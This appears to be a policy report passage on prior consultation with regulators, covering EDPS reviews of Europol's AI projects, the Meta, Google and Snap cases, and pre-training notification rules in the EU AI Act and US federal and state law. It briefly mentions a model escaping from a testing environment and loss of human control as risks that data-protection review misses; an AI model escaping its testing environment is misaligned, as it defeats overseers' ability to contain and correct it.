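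### Do the assessments do any good?

An assessment can improve a project even if no regulator reads it. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of how organisations use these assessments. The review covered older and voluntary assessments as well as those under the GDPR.

The studies report that assessments have benefits. An early assessment can reveal a problem while the design is still easy to change. It requires a team to justify each piece of data it wants to collect, and it gives lawyers and engineers a shared way to discuss risks and safeguards. It can also identify who in the organisation is responsible for fixing a given problem. Organisations found that a written assessment gave them a better basis for talking to regulators, which is some reason to think that consultation could be useful when it happens.

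The same literature describes many assessments that achieved little. Some organisations completed them as a formality and then set them aside. Others started them after settling the design and spending most of the money. Like the EDPS, several researchers found organisations that assessed the risk to themselves rather than to their customers or employees.

Assessors, whether employees or consultants, also face a conflict of interest because they are paid by the organisation that wants the project. One practitioner described tension over the wording of final reports, with pressure to hide the main issues so that critics could make less use of the document. Risk scores are easy to skew under such pressure. Practitioners told researchers that estimating likelihood and severity was vague and depended heavily on who did it.

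It is unclear how often each of these things happens. Only four of the 45 studies used surveys, and many of the qualitative ones did not explain their method of analysis. Some of the favourable accounts come from inside companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that the field needs much more research, and some of the studies they reviewed report little evidence that assessments achieve their goals at a reasonable cost.

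*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who write assessments. It received 29 usable replies in March 2025, mostly from large organisations. 58% of respondents rated their own assessments as good or very good, 38% rated them as acceptable, and one person rated them as poor.

When asked for up to three main challenges, 79% of respondents named the complexity of the processing and 59% named a lack of time. Only 17% named identifying risks, although the most common failing that the EDPS found in its 79 assessments was a similar problem. Hansen and colleagues recruited their respondents through professional networks, and these people may well be better at identifying risks than the average EU agency, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were overconfident. Still, people who assess the wrong kind of risk are unlikely to notice that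 they have trouble identifying risks.

Outsiders seldom get to point this out. In the same survey, 17% of respondents said that their teams included representatives of the people affected, and 7% said that their organisations published the results. Only eight of the EU bodies had a policy of publishing assessments. When an organisation neither consults the regulator nor publishes its assessment, usually only its own staff check its judgement. The data protection officer is the most obvious person to do so, but García Sánchez found cases in which the body had overruled or ignored the officer.

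### Relying on a developer's own view of its risk

Suppose a law required an AI developer to consult a regulator only if the developer's own assessment found a high residual risk in a planned training run. A developer that questioned its assumptions and admitted what it didn't know would have to file and wait, while a more confident competitor with the same plan and evidence could start at once. The regulator would spend its time on the more careful developer, and it could not tell whether a year without filings meant that the runs were safe or that the assessments were poor.

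The problem could be worse for AI than for personal data, because there is no model to test yet and so less evidence to contradict an optimistic risk rating. But the largest AI developers have far more technical expertise than a small EU agency, and their assessments might be much better. The share of inadequate assessments in the EDPS survey therefore doesn't predict the share for AI. Even highly skilled developers would still have an incentive to settle on a lower rating.

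A compute threshold avoids much of this self-judgement, but exceptions can bring it back. If a law exempted runs that the developer considered similar to an earlier one, the developer would again decide whether the regulator heard about the run. Self-judgement could also affect what goes in the file. Many EU bodies wrote the assessment the law required but assessed the wrong risks. An AI developer that chose its own topics could write at length about its legal exposure and the security of its business data, and say little about the harm its model might do to others. A law can reduce this problem by listing the risks that every file must cover.

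Legislators who prefer to let developers judge for themselves whether to consult could at least require them to send the regulator every assessment, including those that found the risk acceptable. The regulator would then read a sample. In 2024 the EDPS similarly asked for cases in which bodies had decided not to consult, and it found weaknesses that no formal consultation would have revealed. Belfield's figures imply five to twenty frontier runs a year, few enough for an AI regulator to read every assessment.

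## What happened when data protection authorities examined AI projects?

The best-documented formal consultations on AI come from Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol collects and analyses data for national police forces, and must consult the EDPS before it introduces certain kinds of processing. Regulators dealt with the best-known commercial cases, at Meta, Google and Snap, through informal talks or enforcement rather than consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR.

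Europol's duty to consult comes from a separate law and applies in different circumstances. Under Article 39 of the Europol Regulation, as it stood in 2021, Europol had to consult about sensitive data and about new types of processing that posed specific risks, particularly through new technology. It had to do so even if it thought its safeguards had dealt with those risks, as under the old prior-checking rules for EU institutions.

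### Models for sorting intercepted messages

In 2020 police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that many criminals used, and Europol kept a copy of the data. It contained more than 60 million message exchanges, too many for analysts to read. According to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, Europol planned to develop seven machine-learning models and run them once over the whole dataset, so that people had fewer messages to check.

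On 21 October 2020 Europol informally asked the EDPS what legal basis it had for developing and using such models, and whether it had to consult formally. The EDPS's *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol* (2022) describes the three months of letters that followed. In November Europol announced a new policy on using operational data to build models, but in January it said it no longer intended to write one. It submitted its impact assessment on 22 January 2021, and the EDPS gave its opinion on 5 March, six weeks later and within the two-month limit.

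In Computer Weekly's account, Europol was less willing. It argued that machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks, until the EDPS started the procedure on its own initiative. The preamble to Europol's regulation left some room for this argument, because it excluded individual operational activities from consultation and covered new IT systems and "substantial changes" to them. So a rule that does not depend on the organisation's own risk rating can still lead to a dispute over what counts as new.

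By then, Europol had already begun development. EDPS inspectors who visited in September 2021 wrote that development had stopped because of the consultation. The investigative outlet Solomon reports that the project ended in February 2021. If that date is right, the project ended before the EDPS gave any opinion on it.

In its opinion, the EDPS wrote that it could not assess whether the plan complied with the law because Europol had provided too little information. The formal notification did not describe the processing, and the general description Europol supplied elsewhere omitted basic details. The EDPS could not tell how Europol would make the models accurate enough, whether it would retrain them, or how it would handle errors in the training data. Europol reported that one ready-made face-matching model was 99.8% accurate on a public set of photographs, but did not say whether this held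 for people of different ages and ethnicities.

The EDPS could normally have suspended its deadline for replying until Europol filled these gaps. It chose not to because Europol had asked it to treat the case as urgent. The EDPS replied quickly but could not tell Europol whether to go ahead.

Other parts of the review were more useful. The EDPS found that Europol had planned meaningful human checks on the models' results. It asked Europol to label any data that came from a model, so that staff could trace a mistake through the agency's databases. It also identified a legal problem that could be found without technical testing. Europol could clearly use models to analyse a case, but the EDPS doubted that the same legal basis allowed it to train them on data from the case. Europol never used the models in operations. Computer Weekly attributes this to Europol's lack of a legal mandate to develop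 AI for criminal investigations. Europol received that mandate only in June 2022.

Europol eventually wrote a policy, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools*, dated 11 June 2021. By September, however, the inspectors had found problems that the EDPS could not have seen in the file. While Europol was developing the models, it had written almost nothing about monitoring their training. After the work stopped, staff drafted all the development documents that the EDPS received, and these only partly reflected what the team had done. In February Europol had assured the EDPS that strict safeguards dealt with bias, but the inspectors concluded that it had not considered the risks of bias or statistical error.

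This is the clearest example of the limits of reviewing a project from its documents alone. The EDPS noticed that the file was incomplete, but it had to visit to establish that the documents were written after the work they described.

### Automating reports of child abuse material

American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. Europol receives many of these reports and passes them to police in the member states. As the number of reports grew, Europol planned a system to download them, compare them with its own records and forward them in near real time.

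Europol asked the EDPS for a consultation on the EU Cares system on 3 February 2023 (EDPS, 2025) and put the system into operation eight months later, in October. Those months included Europol's own work as well as the review, so the consultation delayed the launch by eight months at most.

The main danger was that a mistaken report, or a mistaken match with Europol's records, would lead police to treat an innocent person as an owner or distributor of abuse material. Europol had identified this risk itself, but according to Computer Weekly, the EDPS found that the agency had "failed to fully assess the risks" of automating the process, and asked for more safeguards. Europol agreed to mark suspect data as "unconfirmed", add alerts for anomalies and improve how it removed withdrawn reports.

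These measures change how the system operates and address the risk that the EDPS raised, but it is harder to say how well they work. EU Cares had delivered 780,000 referrals by January 2025, and Computer Weekly could not establish how many were wrong or redundant. The German federal police agency, which receives NCMEC reports directly rather than through Europol's system, found that 48.3% of the 205,728 reports it received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. Automation speeds up the forwarding of bad reports as well as good ones, and the German figure suggests that much of the incoming material may need careful checking, although it isn't an error rate for EU Cares.

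### Buying a facial recognition system

Europol also consulted the EDPS about NeoFace Watch, a product it wanted to buy, made by the Japanese company NEC. NeoFace Watch compares a photograph of a face with a database and lists possible matches. Europol wanted it to replace or complement an older system it had built itself.

Europol was discussing the product by May 2023, and the EDPS gave its opinion in December, ten months before Europol signed a contract. Europol said its market research in 2021 had shown that a commercial system would suit it better, but the EDPS (2023) noted that Europol gave no details of how it had done the research. Europol was asking for a review of a model that NEC had trained and tested.

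Europol cited two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support its choice. In one, NIST said it had not used images from the internet or video surveillance, the kinds Europol would search with. In a related report, NIST found that NEC's algorithm failed to identify people in up to 38% of cases when photographs were taken in poor light. NEC told Computer Weekly that its product had come first in NIST's most recent tests, though even the best available system can do badly on poor images.

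The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned that Europol's facial recognition software might be less accurate for children's faces, and that running the old and new systems side by side could produce inconsistent results. It asked for a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold. Europol then excluded children under 12 from the system.

On 2 and 3 July 2025, eighteen months after the opinion, the EDPS inspected Europol to check whether Europol had followed its advice. According to the EDPS's *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026), trained staff were reviewing possible matches properly, but Europol was still running the old system alongside the new one and generating leads from images below its current quality standard.

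The EDPS had also recommended that Europol show only matches above a certain score, or limit how many it showed, but the software still returned 50 candidates for every search. A search for someone who isn't in the database would produce 50 other people's faces, and the reviewers would have to reject them all. The logs also didn't record how strong each match was, which makes it difficult to investigate a wrong identification later.

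Europol accepted a limit on whose faces it would process, but after a year and a half it had not changed how the software displayed its results. The EDPS issued 29 recommendations after the inspection, which also covered other parts of Europol's work. Without the inspection, the EDPS would have had to rely on Europol's own account of whether it had followed the original advice.

EDPS head Wiewiórowski (2025) said in *Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG)*, a speech to the members of parliament who oversee Europol, that he had judged each use of facial recognition separately and avoided any "blanket greenlight". He believed that linking different sources of child abuse material could justify the technology, so he concentrated on whether it was reliable and fair. Europol told Computer Weekly that a specialist child exploitation unit uses the software.

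### More consultations in 2025

By 2025 consulting the EDPS had become routine for Europol. The EDPS issued eight opinions on the agency's plans that year, and Europol withdrew one other request. Several of the consultations concerned AI, including new models for the "Machine Learning Toolbox", which Europol had mentioned in its 2021 filing. The EDPS issued its *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025) in May. Europol's expanded mandate gave the EDPS a firmer legal basis than before, and the EDPS could explain which rules applied to models built with police data and which to models built with public data.

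One consultation resembled the situation of an AI developer before a training run. To protect children's privacy, Europol wanted a tool that would find faces in images and videos and automatically blur those of minors. But Europol and the EDPS had not settled which rules applied to fine-tuning a model with publicly available data. Europol paused the consultation and decided to resubmit the plan with an updated impact assessment.

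Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, runs a database of evidence of war crimes and other international crimes, which it developed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It has consulted the EDPS about the database in stages, receiving four opinions before 2025 on matters such as secure storage and automated translation, and a fifth in 2025 on software that reads text from images. The EDPS also audited the database in June 2024 and made 31 recommendations, on which Eurojust has since made significant progress.

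Repeated consultation like this suits a system that keeps changing, and a developer that continually updates its models might need something similar. Repeated consultation also takes more of the regulator's time. The EDPS's *Newsletter (119)* (2026) links to ten consultations from 2025 in policing and justice alone.

Not every project goes through this process, because Europol has had separate rules for research and innovation projects since the 2022 reform. It sent the EDPS its first notifications under those rules in 2025. The EDPS is still working out which projects count as research and innovation, which matters a great deal because most AI development can plausibly be called research.

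### Meta, Google and Snap

Meta's case was the closest of the three to consultation before training. In 2024 the company planned to train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe, starting on 26 June. It said it had told European regulators in March. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. On 14 June the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, announced that Meta had paused the plan after intensive talks.

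The Irish authority then asked the EDPB how the GDPR applied to AI models. In December 2024 the board answered that developers could, depending on the circumstances, rely on their "legitimate interests" to train without asking for consent. Meta began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. By then it had made its objection form easier to use, given people more notice, and added measures to filter and de-identify the training data. The Irish authority also asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

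These talks had much the same effect as a formal consultation with a standstill, although neither side had a deadline. Meta could have refused to wait but would have risked an order to stop.

In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard, which was already available elsewhere. The Irish data protection authority, which regulates Google, said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment. When Bard launched in the EU about a month later, it gave users more information and more control over their data. The model behind it already existed, so Google's talks with the authority could affect the product's release but not the original training.

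In September 2024, sixteen months after Google released its language model PaLM 2, the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into whether the company should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model. An inquiry at that point can establish whether Google broke the law and may influence how it prepares for later models, but it can't change how PaLM 2 was designed.

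In Snap's case the regulator acted after launch. Snap added My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat in early 2023. That October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary enforcement notice and warned that Snap might have to stop offering the chatbot in the UK. The regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. The chatbot remained available throughout the investigation. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without a final order.

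### How much did the authorities change?

| Project | Procedure | When the authority became involved | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat models | Formal consultation | After development had begun | Europol stopped development and later wrote a policy |
| EU Cares | Formal consultation | Before use | Labels and alerts for doubtful data |
| NeoFace Watch | Formal consultation | Before purchase | No processing of children under 12 |
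| Face-blurring tool | Formal consultation, paused | During planning | Delay and a new impact assessment |
| Meta's AI training | Informal talks | Before training | Eleven-month delay, easier objections, data filters |
| Google's Bard | Informal talks | After training, before the EU launch | Delay of about a month, more information and controls |
| Snap's My AI | Enforcement | After launch | A new impact assessment |

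The authorities most often changed a project's timing, its paperwork or the safeguards around it. Among these cases, Meta's data filters came closest to changing the training itself. No authority is known to have made a developer choose a different kind of model or drop a capability it wanted. That may be reasonable in data protection, where removing certain data or adding a human check can solve the problem, but it would be less reassuring if the capability itself were the danger.

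Authorities could generally influence more when they were involved earlier. Meta had not started, so it could still filter what went into its models. Snap had already launched, and the most visible result was a better document. But timing doesn't explain everything. Europol ended the EncroChat project when development was already under way, and it left the facial recognition display unchanged even though the EDPS had given its advice before the purchase.

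The effect of the consultation duty is hard to separate from the effect of a threatened order, because the same authority usually handles consultations and can issue orders. The duty clearly mattered at Europol, where it gave the EDPS a file, a reason to ask questions and later a list of recommendations to check. In the companies' cases, authorities got results without a filing. Meta, Google and Snap all had reason to fear an order that would disrupt an important product, and Snap received an explicit warning.

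The facial recognition case suggests that a regulator's advice has less effect when it isn't backed by an order. The EDPS could have ordered Europol to limit the number of matches, but it only recommended a limit, and Europol hadn't introduced one by July 2025. One case can't prove this, and Europol may have had technical reasons for the delay. Even so, an AI regulator would be unwise to assume that a developer has followed its advice just because the developer asked for it.

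Some projects also faced obstacles other than a regulator's doubts. Europol lacked a clear legal mandate for its EncroChat models, so it might eventually have abandoned them even without the consultation. Meta faced complaints and bad publicity as well as questions from the Irish authority. The cases are therefore better evidence of what changed after a regulator stepped in than of whether the regulator caused the change.

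### What data protection review leaves out

In all these cases the authorities examined the use of personal data, not whether a model could escape from a testing environment or help someone attack a computer network. Any AI regulator could usefully ask some of the questions the EDPS put to Europol, such as when the developer will retrain a model and how it will trace errors. But even from good answers, a regulator would learn little about what the finished model can do.

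Even within policing, data protection covers only some of the possible harms. Computer Weekly argues that the EDPS has limited resources and a mandate too narrow to cover all the human rights problems that Europol's AI could cause. Since 2023 Europol has had an internal fundamental rights officer, who writes non-binding assessments. In many of them, the officer admits that "no tools exist for the fundamental rights assessment of tools using artificial intelligence". The officer still cleared NeoFace Watch in November 2024, while warning that false matches could harm a person's right to a fair trial.

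Outsiders can't easily check how thorough these reviews were. Europol has refused to release many of its impact assessments and has heavily redacted other documents because, it says, criminals could exploit the details. Computer Weekly's reporters had five complaints about this pending with the European Ombudsman. AI developers would probably make a similar argument about their training plans, with some justification, because a detailed plan could help competitors or thieves. The public would then have to rely on the regulator's account of what it had reviewed.

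The cases are also few and unusual. Europol is a public agency that can't move its work to another country, and it deals with the same regulator year after year. Meta, Google and Snap attracted attention because they are large and their products were controversial. If a smaller company improved its plans after talking to a regulator, or ignored good advice, there may be no public record.

### Pressure to shorten the wait

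Europol wants faster access to AI tools in emergencies. Its deputy director, Jürgen Ebner, has said that assessing an AI tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights can take six to eight months, according to Harici's *Europol seeks faster AI access to combat sophisticated criminals*. Ebner called a fast track "absolutely necessary" but said it would not override the limits on profiling and live facial recognition.

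The delay is a fair concern when police are dealing with an urgent threat, but the regulator may not be responsible for most of it. In the EncroChat case, the EDPS took six weeks after three months of repeatedly asking Europol for information. Europol could save some time by documenting its models as it develops them, which the inspectors found it had not done.

In June 2026 the European Commission sent the Council of the EU a proposal for a new Europol Regulation. Europol could begin sensitive processing without waiting for the EDPS if Europol considers it "urgent and necessary" or if the EDPS has not given an opinion within two months, according to EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*. EDRi opposes the reform. The EDPS called for robust safeguards and real oversight in its opinion on the proposal that August, according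 to Eunews' *Europol* (2026).

The exception for urgent cases could weaken consultation more than the deadline would. An authority with enough staff can meet a deadline, but it can't stop an agency from deciding that its own project is urgent. Europol described the EncroChat consultation as urgent in 2021, before it had given the EDPS a proper description of the project. Under a rule like the one EDRi describes, Europol might have been able to keep developing the models while the EDPS was still asking what they would do.

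## What must AI developers report before training, and what more has been proposed?

Neither the EU nor the United States currently requires an AI developer to consult a regulator before a large training run. The EU comes closest, requiring developers to notify the European Commission of the most capable models, in some cases before training starts. The US federal government introduced a requirement to report planned runs in 2023, dropped it in January 2025, and now concentrates on models close to release.

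### When developers must notify under the AI Act

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model attains "high-impact capabilities" or the developer learns that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*, online edition of the Act as it stood in July 2026). These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

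So the two weeks start when the developer knows, whether or not training has begun. Recital 112 says only that developers can know "before the training is completed", so notice halfway through a run would fit its wording. According to the recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the notice lets the AI Office anticipate new models coming to market and start talking to their developers early. The notice matters most for models that anyone will be able to download, because the rules are harder to enforce after such a release.

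The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a stricter reading, under which developers should estimate their total compute before starting the main pre-training run, since they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer that settled its estimate on 1 March and began training on 5 March could still notify on 15 March, ten days into the run.

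The guidelines applied the same reading when the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected developers to tell it within two weeks about any systemic-risk model they meant to put on the EU market, even if they were still training it or only planning to. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer could argue that while its plan may still change, it doesn't yet know that the model will cross the threshold.

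A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute. The guidelines accept any estimation method the developer believes is accurate within 30%, so a run honestly estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually use 1.04 × 10^25. The total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model from which the new model is distilled.

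The Commission also treats every version a developer builds from the same pre-training run as one model, so a single notification appears to cover them all, including versions that extensive post-training has made much more capable.

### What the Commission receives

Under the guidelines, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should, in particular, report the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it arrived at that figure. The notification doesn't have to describe the model's expected abilities, the security of the computing cluster or the plan for monitoring the run. By comparison, a controller that consults a data protection authority under the GDPR must submit its full impact assessment.

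The Commission has no duty to reply to a notification unless the developer contests the classification. A developer can argue that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The guidelines advise developers to support this argument with actual or forecast test results and details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The Commission must then accept or reject the argument and give reasons. Before the Commission rejects it, the developer can see a draft decision and respond.

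This exchange has some features of prior consultation, but it only determines which rules apply to the model. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the developer's duties continue until then. Planned safeguards don't count as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk tier, so the Commission doesn't have to say whether they are good enough. A developer that accepts the classification has to tell the Commission less about its model than one that disputes it.

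The AI Office also encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, especially with developers of systemic-risk models. This could resemble Meta's talks with the Irish data protection authority. But the AI Office doesn't have to give a written answer by a set deadline, and developers don't have to wait for one.

### Can the Commission stop a training run?

The AI Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a run before it starts. The Commission can demand information and evaluate models, and it can request three kinds of measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*:

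- steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation
- safeguards, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
- limits on the model's availability on the market, or its withdrawal or recall

The power to request safeguards depends on an evaluation, and before training there is no model to evaluate. Once an early version exists, the Commission could perhaps argue that pausing further training is a safeguard. The developer could reply that Article 93 refers to the market but not to training. No court has ruled on this, but the developer's argument seems stronger.

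Article 93 also provides for a "structured dialogue", in which a developer can offer safeguards and the Commission can make them binding. A developer might offer to postpone a run, but the Commission couldn't use the dialogue to make an unwilling developer do so.

The threat of losing the European market still gives the Commission influence. A company that expects to sell a model in Europe has good reason to listen to concerns before it spends heavily on training. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which comes to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. The Commission has much less influence over a developer that plans to keep the model to itself.

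### Models that stay inside the company

Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced in the ETO AGORA legal database, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. Read alone, this would exclude nearly every training run, and Article 52 would require notice of runs the Act doesn't cover. The two provisions are consistent if the notice duty applies to developers that intend to release the model in the EU. The Commission's instructions for August 2025 support this reading, since they covered runs "with a view to" placing the model on the market.

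On that reading, a company that trains a model purely for its own use would not have to give notice before training. If it decided a year later to sell the model, its duty to notify would arguably begin only then.

The Act's coverage is less clear once employees start using the model. Recital 97, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market "at least" if that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects people's rights there.

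*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the case for wider coverage. A model usually needs software that connects it to data and tools to be useful inside a company, and this makes it part of an AI system. The Act covers systems that a company supplies for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system and put the system into service.

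There are several obstacles to this argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models made and used solely for scientific research. A company could say that a model used to help design its successor is a research tool. Pistillo would limit the exemption by borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats developing a product or scaling up its production as a separate category. Using a frontier model to help build the next commercial model looks more like product development than scientific research.

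But Pistillo also notes that the GDPR's preamble defines scientific research broadly and includes privately funded technological development. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, much of the work inside AI companies could fall outside the Act. A system that only staff in California use may not count as in use "in the Union" either, although the Act can still apply when people in the EU use its output.

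Even if Pistillo is right, the Act would cover an internal model only from its first internal use, which comes after pre-training. That would still be a considerable gain. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI may never have owed the Commission notice of that model's training. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

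### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has assessed as adequate. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* notes that the Code's drafters expected only about five to fifteen companies to fall under its safety and security chapter.

The Code requires much more than Article 52. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks and sends it to the AI Office. By the time it releases a model, it must also provide a Model Report on the risks and safeguards. According to Pistillo, the report describes how the company has used the model, for instance to develop or test other models, and roughly how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. That gives the AI Office some warning of later work, although the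 first report on a new model can arrive long after pre-training.

Signatories to the Code also assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and may "only proceed with the development" or release if they find those risks acceptable. Each company judges its own residual risk, as a controller does under the GDPR, and the Code doesn't require it to wait for the AI Office to agree.

Developers that don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply. The guidelines suggest that these developers compare their own measures with the Code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

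### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models have to address.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In the new requests, the AI Office assumed that developers had already checked whether their models fell under the rules and had prepared the documents. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions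 about risk assessment, incidents and security. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, says that the requests went to more than thirty recipients and that some concerned copyright.

The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems with it. A whistleblower could tell the Commission about a training run that the developer had not reported. If the Commission finds an unreported model, it can classify the model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

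In October the Commission then sent the separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The enforcement steps reported so far have therefore dealt with existing models and past incidents. There is no public example yet of the Commission using a notification to question a planned run.

### Federal reporting in the United States

For a time, the United States had a broader duty to report before training. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report "ongoing or planned" training, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and the results of safety tests.

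In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months, as well as any very large computing cluster. The department would then send questions, and companies would have thirty days to answer. Belfield quotes part of the department's reasoning, which was that the government needed to know how companies protected their models because it could not rely on a model without knowing whether the model could withstand cyberattacks.

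This would often have given the government earlier notice and more information than Article 52 gives the Commission. But it was still only notification, because the department would have had no duty to comment on a plan and the company could have started training without waiting for the questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposed rule.

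A June 2026 executive order addresses the stage between training and release. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is still close to a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

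By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore have no published standards for what to change before training, even though the government can act forcefully against a finished model under export law. A company that consults the government can't easily tell what would satisfy it, and the public can't tell what the government asked for.

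### State laws

In 2024, California came close to requiring AI developers to file before training. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. It would have sent a redacted copy of the protocol to the state's Attorney General, who could have asked for the full version and gone to court over an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General would not have had to review the protocol or reply.

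Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A filter based on compute does miss such smaller models, but this objection is less persuasive against a duty to file a plan than against a law presented as covering every danger.

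Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a further report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law covers companies that have started training a model and intend to use more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't require them to announce the run.

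SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models used inside a company. It explicitly covers catastrophic risks from such use, and large developers must send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These reports can therefore include a model that the company never releases. The first report may still come after training, and the office has no duty to respond.

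New York's RAISE Act is similar, and it doesn't require notice of planned training runs either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

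### Proposals to go further

The risk assessments in Belfield's staged plan would include evidence of the model's expected abilities and risks, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Belfield also proposes that auditors receive usage reports from the largest data centres, and that runs be halted if they break the rules, including the duty to notify. Governments could make access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

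Belfield's separate paper on information sharing explains how an authority could use a file before any model exists. Training time, compute, the amount of data and expected ability should be roughly consistent with one another, because scaling laws link them. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but plans to use 50,000 of the A100 chips described earlier for three months. At their rated speed, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the declared amount. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as other work on the same cluster, but the authority would know to ask for one. An Article 52 notification would reveal the mismatch only if its description of the estimate happened to include the number of chips and the length of the run.

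The paper also suggests that an authority could compare the file with what happens later. For example, if a developer promised outside testers eight weeks with the model but gave them only two, it would have to explain why.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a system of full authorisation, in which national AI safety institutes would become regulators and issue three types of licence. Developers would need one to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a second type. Developers building applications on a licensed model would need a third, but approval would be automatic if they didn't make the model significantly more capable. The regulators could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and order shutdowns.

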